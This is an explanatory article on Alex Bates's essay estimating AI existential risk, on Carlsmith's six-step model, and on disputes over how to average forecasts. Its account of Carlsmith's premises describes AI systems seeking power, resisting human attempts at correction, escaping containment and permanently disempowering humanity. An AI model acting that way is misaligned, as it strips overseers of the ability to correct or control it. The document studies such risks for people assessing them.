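# Froolow's "Dissolving" AI Risk: parameter uncertainty in multi-stage estimates of AI catastrophe

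## The essay, the prize contest and the six-stage model

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* is a 2022 essay about how to estimate the probability that an AI nobody controls will permanently disempower humanity. Its author, Alex Bates, is a health economist who writes as Froolow on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Bates noted that most models of such a loss-of-control catastrophe divide it into steps that must all happen, then multiply together a best guess of each step's probability. He argued that carrying the uncertainty about every step through the multiplication makes low probabilities of catastrophe far more common than intuition suggests. His best overall estimate was about 1.6%.

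An estimate of this kind is a stage model, which splits a catastrophe into successive steps and multiplies together the probability of each step given the steps before it. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about those probabilities, and structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right steps, joined in the right way. Bates addressed only parameter uncertainty. He planned a separate essay on structure and warned that his results hold only under quite specific structural assumptions.

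Bates came to AI risk from outside the field. In an earlier contest for criticism of effective altruism, he had argued that the movement handles uncertainty badly. The judges replied that he had not shown why formal uncertainty analysis matters in fields with little hard measurement, and he wrote the AI essay to show why it does. He admitted to "lapsed AI Risk credentials" and said that his point was statistical and did not rest on any new insight into AI.

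### The Future Fund's prize and its successor

A prize contest prompted Froolow's essay. The Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, expected to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based partly on its beliefs about AI. On 23 September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, by Nick Beckstead, William MacAskill and colleagues, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform or change those beliefs.

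The Fund stated its beliefs as probabilities so that entrants had specific claims to argue against. Bates addressed its 15% estimate of the chance that, if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its future potential because it loses control of AGI. The Fund defined AGI, roughly, as AI that can do any job a human can do for $25 an hour or less, or that transforms the economy as much as such AI would. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that persuaded it to lower its estimate to 7% or raise it to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that persuaded it to go below 3% or above 75%. Bates's estimate of 1.6% would have met the 3% threshold if the Fund had adopted it.

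Beckstead said in a footnote that the probabilities, including the 15%, were his own and not necessarily those of his team or its funders. He was sympathetic to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, though he thought its final figure "perhaps somewhat low". He said he would probably update if someone persuaded him that the probabilities of the report's premises should be much higher or lower. Bates built his essay on that report.

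In the announcement, Beckstead said that the figures were "fair betting odds" and did not rest on detailed models backed by strong empirical regularities. The Fund would be roughly indifferent between betting for a proposition at those odds and betting against it. At 15%, for example, someone would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the catastrophe happens (ignoring the difficulty of collecting). Critics later used this definition to dispute whether 1.6% was an answer to the Fund's question at all.

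The Future Fund never judged the entries as planned. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Within weeks, Open Philanthropy, another large grantmaker in the same circles (since renamed Coefficient Giving), promised a new contest. Jason Schukraft announced it on 21 November 2022 in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, with less prize money, different judges and a different definition of a winning entry. He wrote that it was "not a continuation" of the old contest, but work posted since the Future Fund's announcement was eligible, so entrants such as Bates could resubmit.

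The new contest opened in March 2023 and closed on 31 May. It had two questions. The first was when AGI would arrive, and the second, almost identical to Beckstead's, was how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if somebody developed AGI by 2070. Open Philanthropy set aside $225,000 for six winners and asked for essays that influenced its views, which was a looser test than moving a probability past a fixed threshold.

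The contest received 135 submissions. In September 2023, Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* named Bates as one of two winners of a $25,000 third prize. The award is evidence that informed readers found the essay worth arguing with, but only weak evidence that they believed its 1.6% estimate. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries, that they sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

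### Carlsmith's six steps

Bates needed a model to carry uncertainty through, so he searched the archives of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, for work that laid out the steps to catastrophe and gave each a probability. He counted eleven models, but ten were reviews of the eleventh that put new numbers on the same steps. He excluded well-known books and papers on AI risk because they gave no probabilities.

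The eleventh was Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the report that Beckstead had praised. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, but when he first made the text public, in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he presented it as his personal view, "rough, unstable", and not his employer's. He examined the worry that power will often be useful to a capable system that plans ahead, whatever its goal. If people build such systems with faulty goals and lose control of them, the systems, unlike a crashed plane, may actively resist human attempts to correct the problem.

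Carlsmith turned this worry into six claims about the world by 2070. They concern what he calls APS systems. These AI systems have *advanced* capability in fields that confer power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans towards objectives (agentic *planning*), and their picture of the world includes what they could gain by holding power over people (*strategic* awareness). Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

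| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
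| 5. This scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Steps 3 and 5, at 40% each, lower the result most; the other four alone would multiply to 32%. At step 3, Carlsmith found it hard to judge how difficult safe systems would be to build compared with unsafe ones that someone would still be tempted to deploy, partly because ordinary testing might expose many problems first. At step 5, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, which he equated with about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the loss of all human control, and that such a shock might prompt the world to take the danger seriously. He said he had not thought very much about the 95% at step 6.

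He treated the 5% as uncertain. When he put low-end and high-end values into the steps, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also tried drawing the step probabilities at random from ranges, which narrowed the spread somewhat but missed some of the correlations between steps. A footnote in the report therefore already contained a rough version of Bates's exercise, but Bates thought a systematic treatment was missing.

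Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that every step must occur for the catastrophe to follow, so adding a step can never raise the total probability. In a disjunctive model, any one of several routes is enough, and adding a route can never lower the total. Carlsmith knew that his six steps did not cover every route to catastrophe. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of step 2. He therefore called the product of his six probabilities a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six steps.

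Carlsmith's own estimate soon rose by more than that. In May 2022 he added a note putting the probability by 2070 above 10%. Bates looked for revised figures for the separate steps and found none, so readers can't tell from the note which step's estimate had changed. In November 2025 Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology AI companies are building has a "significant (read: double-digit)" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This estimate is hard to compare with his original 5% because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't broken into steps, but it is well above both that figure and Bates's.

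### How Bates changed the question

Carlsmith's 5% and Beckstead's 15% are closer than they look because they answer different questions. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six steps, including the arrival of the technology, happen by 2070. Beckstead estimated the probability of catastrophe once AGI has arrived. Without the first step, Carlsmith's remaining five multiply to 7.9%, about half of Beckstead's figure, though the comparison is loose because APS systems and AGI are not quite the same thing. Carlsmith said that considering later dates, or assuming that sufficiently advanced systems exist, would raise his estimate.

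Bates wanted to answer Beckstead's question, so he could not simply reuse the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers. He rewrote the steps and collected new answers. The respondents were to assume that somebody invents AGI, and the catastrophe could come at any time afterwards. In the place that the invention step had left free he put a new one, to separate an AI that escapes control from an AI that does what a malicious or reckless person tells it to do. His chain again has six links:

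1. There are strong incentives to build AGI systems and to use them for real tasks.
2. Aligned systems, meaning ones that reliably pursue what people intend, are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy.
3. Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity.
4. AGI meets "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a great deal of damage.
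5. The trouble scales up until roughly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe for humans.

Bates justified the third link by saying, not quite accurately, that Carlsmith's model does not distinguish loss of control from misuse. Carlsmith requires the power-seeking at step 4 to be unintended and to stem from problems with the systems' objectives, and a footnote excludes scenarios where AI empowers human actors in the wrong ways. The rewritten fourth link drops that requirement and covers only whether AGI gets the opportunity to do damage, so only the separate misuse link makes the distinction in Bates's chain.

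Read literally, the third link excludes some loss-of-control catastrophes from the total. For example, someone might deliberately set one AGI system on a catastrophic task and be stopped, and a different system might escape control years later. This would ordinarily be called a loss-of-control catastrophe, but the total would not include it. How much this matters depends on how often both kinds of trouble would occur in the same world, and the chain has no parameter for this.

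### Odds, averages and independence

The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% means odds of 1/9, and 50% means odds of 1. Conversely, the probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

If two forecasters answer 10% and 50%, the *arithmetic mean*, or ordinary average, is 30%. The *geometric mean of odds* is the nth root of the product of the n answers' odds, converted back to a probability. Here the odds are 1/9 and 1, so their product is 1/9 and its square root is 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. The gap between the two means is small in this example, but it widens quickly when some answers are close to zero, because a tiny probability greatly lowers the product of the odds while barely changing the ordinary average.

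*Independence* needs more care, because the word could apply to two different things here. The steps in Carlsmith's chain do not have to be independent events. Each of his probabilities already assumes the earlier steps, and the multiplication

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

is exact however closely the events hang together. For Bates, who combined the answers of many people, the question is whether those answers are independent from one step to the next. Imagine a group in which half the members say 80% at two successive steps and the other half say 20% at both. Anyone who hears a member's first answer can predict the second, so the two stages are correlated. They would be independent if a member who said 80% at the first step were no more likely than anyone else to say 80% at the second.

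## How the essay resampled 42 people's answers, and what it found

### The survey

Bates put his six questions to readers of LessWrong, the EA Forum and Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander with much the same readership. He left out the AI Alignment Forum, a more specialised site, because he misread his notes. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them called themselves experts, some only marginally. The table shows the average answers that *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports, calculated as geometric means of odds. Each question assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

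| Question | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 2. Aligned systems at first much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| 3. Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| 4. AGI meets high-impact inputs | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| 5. The trouble scales up to permanent disempowerment | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
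| Loss-of-control catastrophe, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The six averages for the whole group multiply to 18.7%, which Bates later compared with his 1.6%. The 18.7% is fairly close to the 23.2% that people gave when he asked them directly for the overall probability, and he took this as a sign that the answers were consistent.

The experts were more worried, which Bates attributed to selection, since people who find AI alarming are more likely to become experts. Most of the gap comes from the fifth step, which he read as a question about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, though he somewhat overstated its share by attributing almost all of the gap to it. Replacing the whole group's answer at that step with the experts' 75.9% multiplies the product of the six steps by 1.33, while replacing all six answers multiplies it by 1.58. Most of the rest comes from the misuse step,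 where the experts thought it more likely that nobody would give AGI a catastrophic task.

Bates used all 42 responses for his main result. He argued that there is no objective test of expertise here, and that the full group's figure was closer to the Future Fund's 15%. The second reason is strange in an essay that set out to overturn the 15% figure, but he said he had committed to using the full group before he knew the results.

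Froolow acknowledged several faults in the survey. He thought his worst omission was not telling respondents how to treat other disasters. Some allowed for the chance that something else would destroy humanity first and others assumed that nothing would, so the average answers are probably a little too high. Respondents also understood "alignment" in different ways. He asked for single numbers, but some people said that a single number misrepresented their views, for instance because they thought a high and a low probability were both plausible and a middle one unlikely. He also did not tell respondents to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, as the prize question does. Seven expected it later and three expected it in 2070 itself. He kept them in because their answers did not differ significantly from the rest, though with so few of them only a large difference would have been detectable.

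Before calculating anything, Bates changed answers of 100% to 99% and answers of 0% to 1%. A probability of 100% has no odds, since p/(1 − p) would divide by zero, and a single 0% would make every product containing it zero. He assumed that people who gave these answers only meant that they were almost certain. He acknowledged that someone who answered 99.9% now counts as more certain than someone who answered 100%. Choosing a different replacement for one answer would change the geometric mean of all the products only slightly. If he had replaced one person's 0% with 0.1% instead of 1%, every product containing it would be ten times smaller, but only one draw in 42 at that step would pick it, so the geometric mean would fall by about a twentieth, say from 1.6% to 1.5%.

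### A method from the search for aliens

Bates took his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which examined a puzzle that goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi. The galaxy has so many stars that alien civilisations should be common, yet nobody has seen any. Estimates of their number usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets with life. Most people who use it choose a single best guess for each factor.

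A toy example in the paper shows how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any given star, and that each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilisations. Taken at face value, this gives an empty galaxy a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy came out empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because some combinations of factors produce thousands.

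For the real equation, they took published estimates apart and recombined them. A computer repeatedly picked one published value at random for each of the seven factors and multiplied them together. Of the original estimates, 64% put more than 100 civilisations in the galaxy. The recombined estimates had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% fell below one. Someone who trusted this literature should therefore not be greatly surprised to find the galaxy empty.

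Bates did the same with his survey. For each of the six steps, he drew one person's answer at random, so the six answers could come from six different people. He then multiplied them to get a *resampled estimate*, which he calls a synthetic point estimate. With 42 answers at every step, about 5.5 billion combinations are possible, and he drew 5,000. Drawing each step separately treats the answers as independent from one step to the next.

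Sandberg and colleagues built ranges for the factors from scientific knowledge as well as from opinion, including the chemistry of how life might begin. With these science-based ranges, 52% of the results fell below one civilisation. Bates had nothing comparable for AI, so his ranges consist entirely of the disagreement among his respondents. He conceded that his result is, strictly speaking, about what people with an interest in AI risk believe, and he thought this was the weakest part of his argument.

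### Why the products bunch near zero

Bates explained the effect with the answers to the fifth step, which spread fairly evenly around 60%. Suppose all six steps had this spread. Six draws of 60% multiply to about 5%. Small deviations from 60% nearly cancel out, so a draw of 70% almost makes up for one of 50%.

A very low draw lowers the product far more than any high draw can raise it. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, which is well below 5%, and the remaining step can't raise that figure because no probability exceeds 100%. Replacing a 60% draw with 10% divides the product by six, whereas replacing it with 100% multiplies the product by only 1.67. It would therefore take between three and four draws of 100% in place of 60% to offset a single 10%.

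A resampled estimate therefore tends to be low if any one of its six draws is low. According to a count Bates gave in the comments, 19 of the roughly 250 answers in his survey were below 10%. If those 19 answers were spread evenly over the steps, about 38% of the resampled estimates would contain at least one of them.

In another reply he used a smaller case. A chain has two stages, and the probability at each is either 3% or 33%, with equal chance. That gives four equally likely products:

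| | Second stage 3% | Second stage 33% |
|---|---|---|
| **First stage 3%** | 0.09% | 0.99% |
| **First stage 33%** | 0.99% | 10.89% |

Three of the four products are below 1%, even though the average at each stage is 18%. The ordinary average of the four products is 3.24%. Bates argued that if a decision depends on whether the risk is under 1%, it helps to know that it is in three cases out of four, and an average doesn't show this.

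### The results

The 5,000 resampled estimates had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%, the essay's headline figure, while their ordinary average was 9.65%. The 1.6% is an approximation, because Bates's computer refused to take a 5,000th root. (A commenter pointed out that averaging the logarithms would have avoided the problem.)

Bates cared more about the spread. In the text of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, about 38% of the simulations are in the lowest band of risk and another 13% or so fall between that band and 3%, so roughly half are under 3%. About 5% have a risk of 50% or more. A forum commenter cited somewhat different shares, with 33.2% under 1% and 7.6% above 35%. If the lowest band in the text also ends at 1%, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 38% and 33.2%, since two runs of 5,000 draws should agree to within about two percentage points. Bates more likely revised the data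 or the spreadsheet between the two runs.

Froolow treated each simulation as a possible world and concluded that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%. He also pointed out that a pessimist could use the same numbers to argue for more concern. If the ordinary average is 9.65% and 51% of the worlds are below 3%, the average among the remaining worlds must be between about 17% and 20%. Anyone who learned that we don't live in a low-risk world would therefore have to roughly double their estimate of the risk.

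### Other inputs and a shorter chain

Bates reran the calculation with the 14 experts' answers and got a flatter distribution and a higher geometric mean. In another run, he used the step probabilities from Carlsmith and the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, treated the invention of AGI as certain, and multiplied the odds at the other steps by 1.5. This raised the overall figure to the Future Fund's 15%. For example, Carlsmith's own probabilities of 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% become roughly 86%, 50%, 74%, 50% and 97%, and their product rises from 7.9% to 15%. Bates called the adjustment completely ad hoc.

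The runs on the experts' answers and on the adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers both kept the lopsided shape, but in each only 35% to 40% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%. The claim Bates most wanted to get across, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, holds narrowly for the full survey but is false for these two runs. Bates reported the percentages but did not point out that they contradict his claim.

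He also tested whether the method would produce a skew even without wide disagreement, by varying each of Carlsmith's original figures by at most 1%. The products stayed close to Carlsmith's 5%, because changing six factors by 1% of their values can change their product by only about 6% of its value. This makes a gross mistake in the spreadsheet unlikely and confirms that the skew comes from wide disagreement. It doesn't show whether the disagreement among 42 readers is a good measure of how uncertain anyone should be.

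Another worry is that an author could push the result as low as he liked by adding uncertain steps. Bates responded by shortening the chain from six steps to four. He merged permanent disempowerment with existential catastrophe, because one may always lead to the other, and merged the real-world use of AGI with its access to high-impact inputs. Very low-risk worlds became somewhat rarer, because six low draws could no longer be multiplied together, but the geometric mean hardly changed.

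The steady geometric mean offers only limited reassurance, because merging steps could hardly have changed it. Merging two steps means multiplying each person's two answers together before sampling, and the geometric mean of the products is the same whether the two answers come from one person or two. (This is exact for probabilities and roughly true for odds when the products are small.) The drop in very low-risk worlds is therefore the more informative result.

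### Advice to funders

Bates thought most AI safety work that was worth its cost before his essay would still be worth it afterwards, and he did not conclude that funders should spend less. A 1.6% risk is not small when the stakes are this high. He said he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had a 1.6% chance of killing him.

Froolow advised against planning for the average risk. In the comments, he compared it to buying a house that, according to the estate agent, has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that an electrician called Smith did terrible work in the area. Any house Smith wired has a 50% chance of fire each year, and any other house has about a 1% chance. The owner should first find out who did the wiring, then sell or rewire the house if it was Smith, or save money on insurance if it was someone else.

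Bates wanted funders to prepare separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds, and to spend far more on finding out which one we live in. It might be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI if the risk is high. In a low-risk world, governments could treat AGI as they treat natural pandemics, mostly trusting one another until something goes wrong and then spending heavily. He thought that knowing which world we live in could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions.

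To find the most informative question, Froolow compared the simulations with a risk under 3% to those above 35% at each step. Answers about incentives were similar in both groups, while answers about misuse and containment differed most between them. He set misuse aside, because a world in which somebody orders an AI to destroy humanity is not safe, and recommended research on whether people could contain a misaligned AI. He wrote that we very likely live in a safe world if the chance of containing it is about 60% or higher.

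That goes too far. With the other five steps at their survey averages, a 40% chance that containment fails still gives a total of 13%, and that chance would have to drop to about 9% to bring the total under 3%. A 40% chance does nearly rule out a total above 35%, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor.

One commenter doubted that the simulated worlds correspond to anything research could discover. Two people might both answer 50%, one because he thinks our survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and the other because she thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard and can't tell which. The survey records the same number for both, but research could settle the matter only for the second person, and the comparison with house wiring fits only her answer.

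Bates was also inconsistent about which question matters most. In the forum version, he names containment in the summary and recommendations, but says in the conclusion that the best early way to tell the two kinds of world apart is the probability that alignment turns out to be easy. In the PDF of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* on Open Philanthropy's website, he names alignment in both the summary and the conclusion. The PDF seems to be the earlier text, so he probably changed his mind and overlooked the conclusion when revising. In both versions, his discussion of the simulations favours containment.

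## Why the choice of average decides the headline figure

The same 5,000 resampled estimates have an ordinary average of 9.65% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%. It matters which average is right, because 1.6% met the threshold for the Future Fund's largest prize, while the Fund offered nothing for lowering its estimate to 9.65%.

### Uncertainty leaves the ordinary average alone

When two quantities are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means:

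E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y]

The same holds for six quantities. In Bates's two-stage example, each stage has an arithmetic mean of 18%. Multiplying 18% by 18% gives 3.24%, which is also the arithmetic mean of the four possible products. Using a plain 18% at both stages therefore gives the same answer as carrying all the uncertainty through. The geometric mean of odds of those four products, however, is about 1.0%.

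The same is true of the survey. A commenter predicted that the ordinary average of the resampled estimates would approach the product of the six stage averages as the number of draws grew, so finding it didn't require a simulation. Bates multiplied the stage averages and got 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the resampling. He attributed the gap to missing answers, though with 5,000 draws chance alone could easily produce it.

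This weakens his explanation of why other people's estimates are too high. He thought analysts who multiply single best guesses ignore their uncertainty, but a single number can already reflect it. Someone who thinks a step has either a 10% or a 70% chance, and has no idea which, should say 40%.

One commenter told Bates that either his respondents' probabilities were too high or the risk was well above 1.6%. Bates chose the first option, because respondents gave single numbers when "in reality there will be uncertainty over those probabilities". But if each number is already the respondent's average and the steps are independent, adding the uncertainty back does not change the average risk. His reply works only for respondents who reported something other than their average, such as the value they thought most likely.

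### Where the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from

The 18.7% comes from averaging the answers at each stage and then multiplying the averages, while the 1.6% comes from multiplying the answers first and then averaging the products. The order would make no difference with the ordinary average, but it makes a large difference with the geometric mean of odds, because answers near 100% pull this average up just as answers near 0% pull it down. For example, answers of 50% and 99% have an ordinary average of 74.5% but a geometric mean of odds of 90.9%. The survey answers were high at most stages, so using the geometric mean of odds raised the stage averages, but most of the products were low, so it lowered their average.

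| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds at each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ordinary average at each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Multiply random draws, then take the ordinary average | 9.65% |
| Multiply random draws, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The resampling comes in between the second and third rows, where the result barely moves. The rest of the fall comes from switching averages.

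When a commenter asked why the two figures were so far apart, Bates conceded that he had changed how he calculated them halfway through a table, which he called "a tiny bit naughty". He said that everyone else had implicitly been multiplying averages, and that he wanted to highlight the discrepancy. Carlsmith, however, had multiplied one person's estimates without averaging anyone's odds.

### Bets and scores

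The Future Fund defined its probabilities as fair betting odds. Ross, a commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no connection with the prizes, argued that only the ordinary average gives fair odds. At 1.6%, Bates should be happy to accept two cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the catastrophe happens. But if our world is picked at random from the 5,000 simulated ones, that ticket is worth 9.65 cents.

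Ross illustrated the point with a coin example in which the geometric mean of probabilities gives the wrong answer. Bates had used the geometric mean of odds, which gives the right answer in that example. A later comment in the thread gave an example in which the geometric mean of odds is wrong too. A player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time. The player doesn't know which, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The player is offered a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, which is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%.

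The ordinary average is 25%, so the player should accept. Of 100 such players, half with each kind of coin, about 25 would win, and together they would end up $500 ahead. The geometric mean of odds is about 9.0%, which would lead the player to refuse. (The commenter gave 9.85%, but that is the odds, before conversion into a probability.)

Another objection is that the headline figure is too low to be the overall probability of catastrophe across the simulated worlds. By one commenter's figures, 7.6% of those worlds have a risk above 35%, so the overall probability would be at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.66%, even if every other world were perfectly safe. The essay's own text gives a similar minimum, since about 5% of the simulations have a risk of 50% or more, which contributes at least 2.5%.

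Bates suggested in a footnote that a different kind of bet, settled by the Brier score, might favour the geometric mean of odds. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the average risk across the worlds is m and the forecast is f, the expected score is

m(1 − f)² + (1 − m)f² = m(1 − m) + (f − m)²

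which is lowest when f equals m, the ordinary average. With m at 9.65%, a forecast of 9.65% has an expected score of 0.087 and a forecast of 1.6% has one of 0.094. Bates later withdrew the footnote and said he had no idea what he had meant by it.

### Why the comparison with aliens fails

Bates quoted a thought experiment by Scott Alexander to explain his method. God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find no civilisations, since there is a 50% chance that none exist.

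A commenter pointed out that this reasoning does not carry over to AI risk. The average number of civilisations can badly mislead someone who wants the probability that there are none, whereas an average of probabilities is itself a probability. If a coin flip decides whether humanity has a 3% or a 33% chance of extinction, its overall chance of extinction is 18%.

The paper on the Fermi paradox supports the ordinary average. In its toy example, the 21% probability of an empty galaxy is the share of random draws in which the galaxy was empty. That share amounts to an ordinary average of the chance of emptiness over all the draws. The matching average for AI risk is 9.65%.

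### The case for the geometric mean of odds

In support of his choice, Bates cited Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine several people's forecasts, largely because it has done well in practice. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the ordinary average and the median. Simon M, a forum commenter, tested it on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where it had a better Brier score than the ordinary average, 0.130 against 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122 respectively, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of average.

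Sevilla also argued that the ordinary average wastes information from confident experts. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an insider says 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5%, and it barely changes if the insider says 0.01% instead. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 1.04% to 0.33%.

His main theoretical argument is that with the geometric mean of odds, it doesn't matter whether one combines the experts' estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts give 10% and 50%, and they agree that some new evidence should triple the odds. The geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to 25%, and tripling those odds gives 50%. Updating each expert first gives 25% and 75%, which also combine to 50%. With the ordinary average, the result is 56% if one combines first and 50% if one updates first. A critic replied that the evidence should also change how much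 we trust each expert, because the expert at 50% had more reason to expect it and so deserves more weight afterwards. With that correction, the ordinary average gives 56% in either order.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, argues the opposite. (Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.) Suppose that exactly one of three events must happen, and that each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event a probability of 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only about 97%. Rescaling them would fix the total, but then the probability of one event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. The post recommends the ordinary average of the probabilities when one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which.

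One reader answered with a simulation in which well-calibrated experts look at the same developing situation at different moments. The more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who looked later and knew more, and the geometric mean of odds did better than the ordinary average. Sevilla makes an exception to his rule for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, where he recommends the ordinary average.

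Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper, doubted that any one rule suits every purpose. If two experts put the probability of winning a gamble that pays 500 at 10% and 0.1%, the gamble is worth about 25 under the ordinary average and about 5 under the geometric mean of odds, so only the ordinary average favours it over a sure gain of 10. If the second expert said 0.0000001% instead, the gamble would be worth less than the sure 10 under the geometric mean of odds even if it paid 500,000. Ord thought it was crazy to reject that gamble when one of the two experts gives it a one-in-ten chance.

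He also described a case in which every average gives the wrong answer. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately reports a 50% chance that the third player will win. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player is certain to win. The correct combined forecast is therefore 100%, but nobody could work that out from the two 50% forecasts without knowing how the players arrived at them.

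### Forecasts or possible worlds?

The dispute is about what the 5,000 products represent. The geometric mean of odds is a defensible way to combine them if they are forecasts by well-informed people, but the laws of probability require the ordinary average if they are possible worlds, one of which is ours. Bates wrote that the choice of average depended on whether his processing had left the numbers more like forecasts or more like outcomes, and he described his preference for the geometric mean of odds as weak.

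Froolow needs to read the products both as possible worlds and as forecasts, but the two readings conflict. His claim that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3% makes sense only if the products are worlds, and in that case the overall risk is 9.65%. The products also don't look much like forecasts, since almost every one combines answers from several people and nobody in the survey holds the resulting view. Sevilla's evidence comes from forecasts that people actually made about a whole event. The survey also contains forecasts of this kind, because Bates asked respondents directly for the overall probability. The geometric mean of odds for those answers is 23.2%.

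A commenter proposed combining respondents' answers at each step with the geometric mean of odds, carrying the remaining uncertainty through the chain, and then taking the ordinary average. On the survey's numbers, this would give 18.7% if no uncertainty remained after the answers were combined, and about 9.7% if the remaining uncertainty were as wide as the disagreement between respondents.

### What a distribution of risks is good for

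Bates thought the argument over averages was secondary. He regarded the distribution as the valuable part of his essay and said that no average could replace it. He pointed out that the average human has slightly fewer than two legs, but a shop that stocked trousers with 1.97 legs would not sell any.

His example of the faulty wiring partly supports him. Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses for the average risk of fire to be 10%. Suppose a fire costs $300,000, and rewiring costs $20,000 and brings the risk in one of Smith's houses down to 1%. An owner who looks one year ahead and can't find out who did the wiring should rewire, at an expected cost of $23,000 instead of $30,000. An owner who can find out will rewire only if it was Smith, which brings the expected cost down to about $6,700. The information is worth about $16,000, which an owner couldn't work out from the 10% average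 alone.

The ordinary average still matters in this example. A company that insured the whole neighbourhood would pay for fires in 10% of the houses each year. It would soon go bankrupt if it set its premiums by the geometric mean of odds, which is 2.3%.

One commenter used a game to show how arbitrary it can be to divide worlds into high-risk and low-risk ones. The player draws an urn, then a ball from that urn, and has a 10% chance overall of drawing a dangerous ball. Many different sets of urns give the same 10% risk.

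| Risk in each urn | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds | Chance of an urn with under 3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 10% | 4.6% | 50% |
| 0.1% (nine times in ten) or 99.1% | 10% | 0.3% | 90% |

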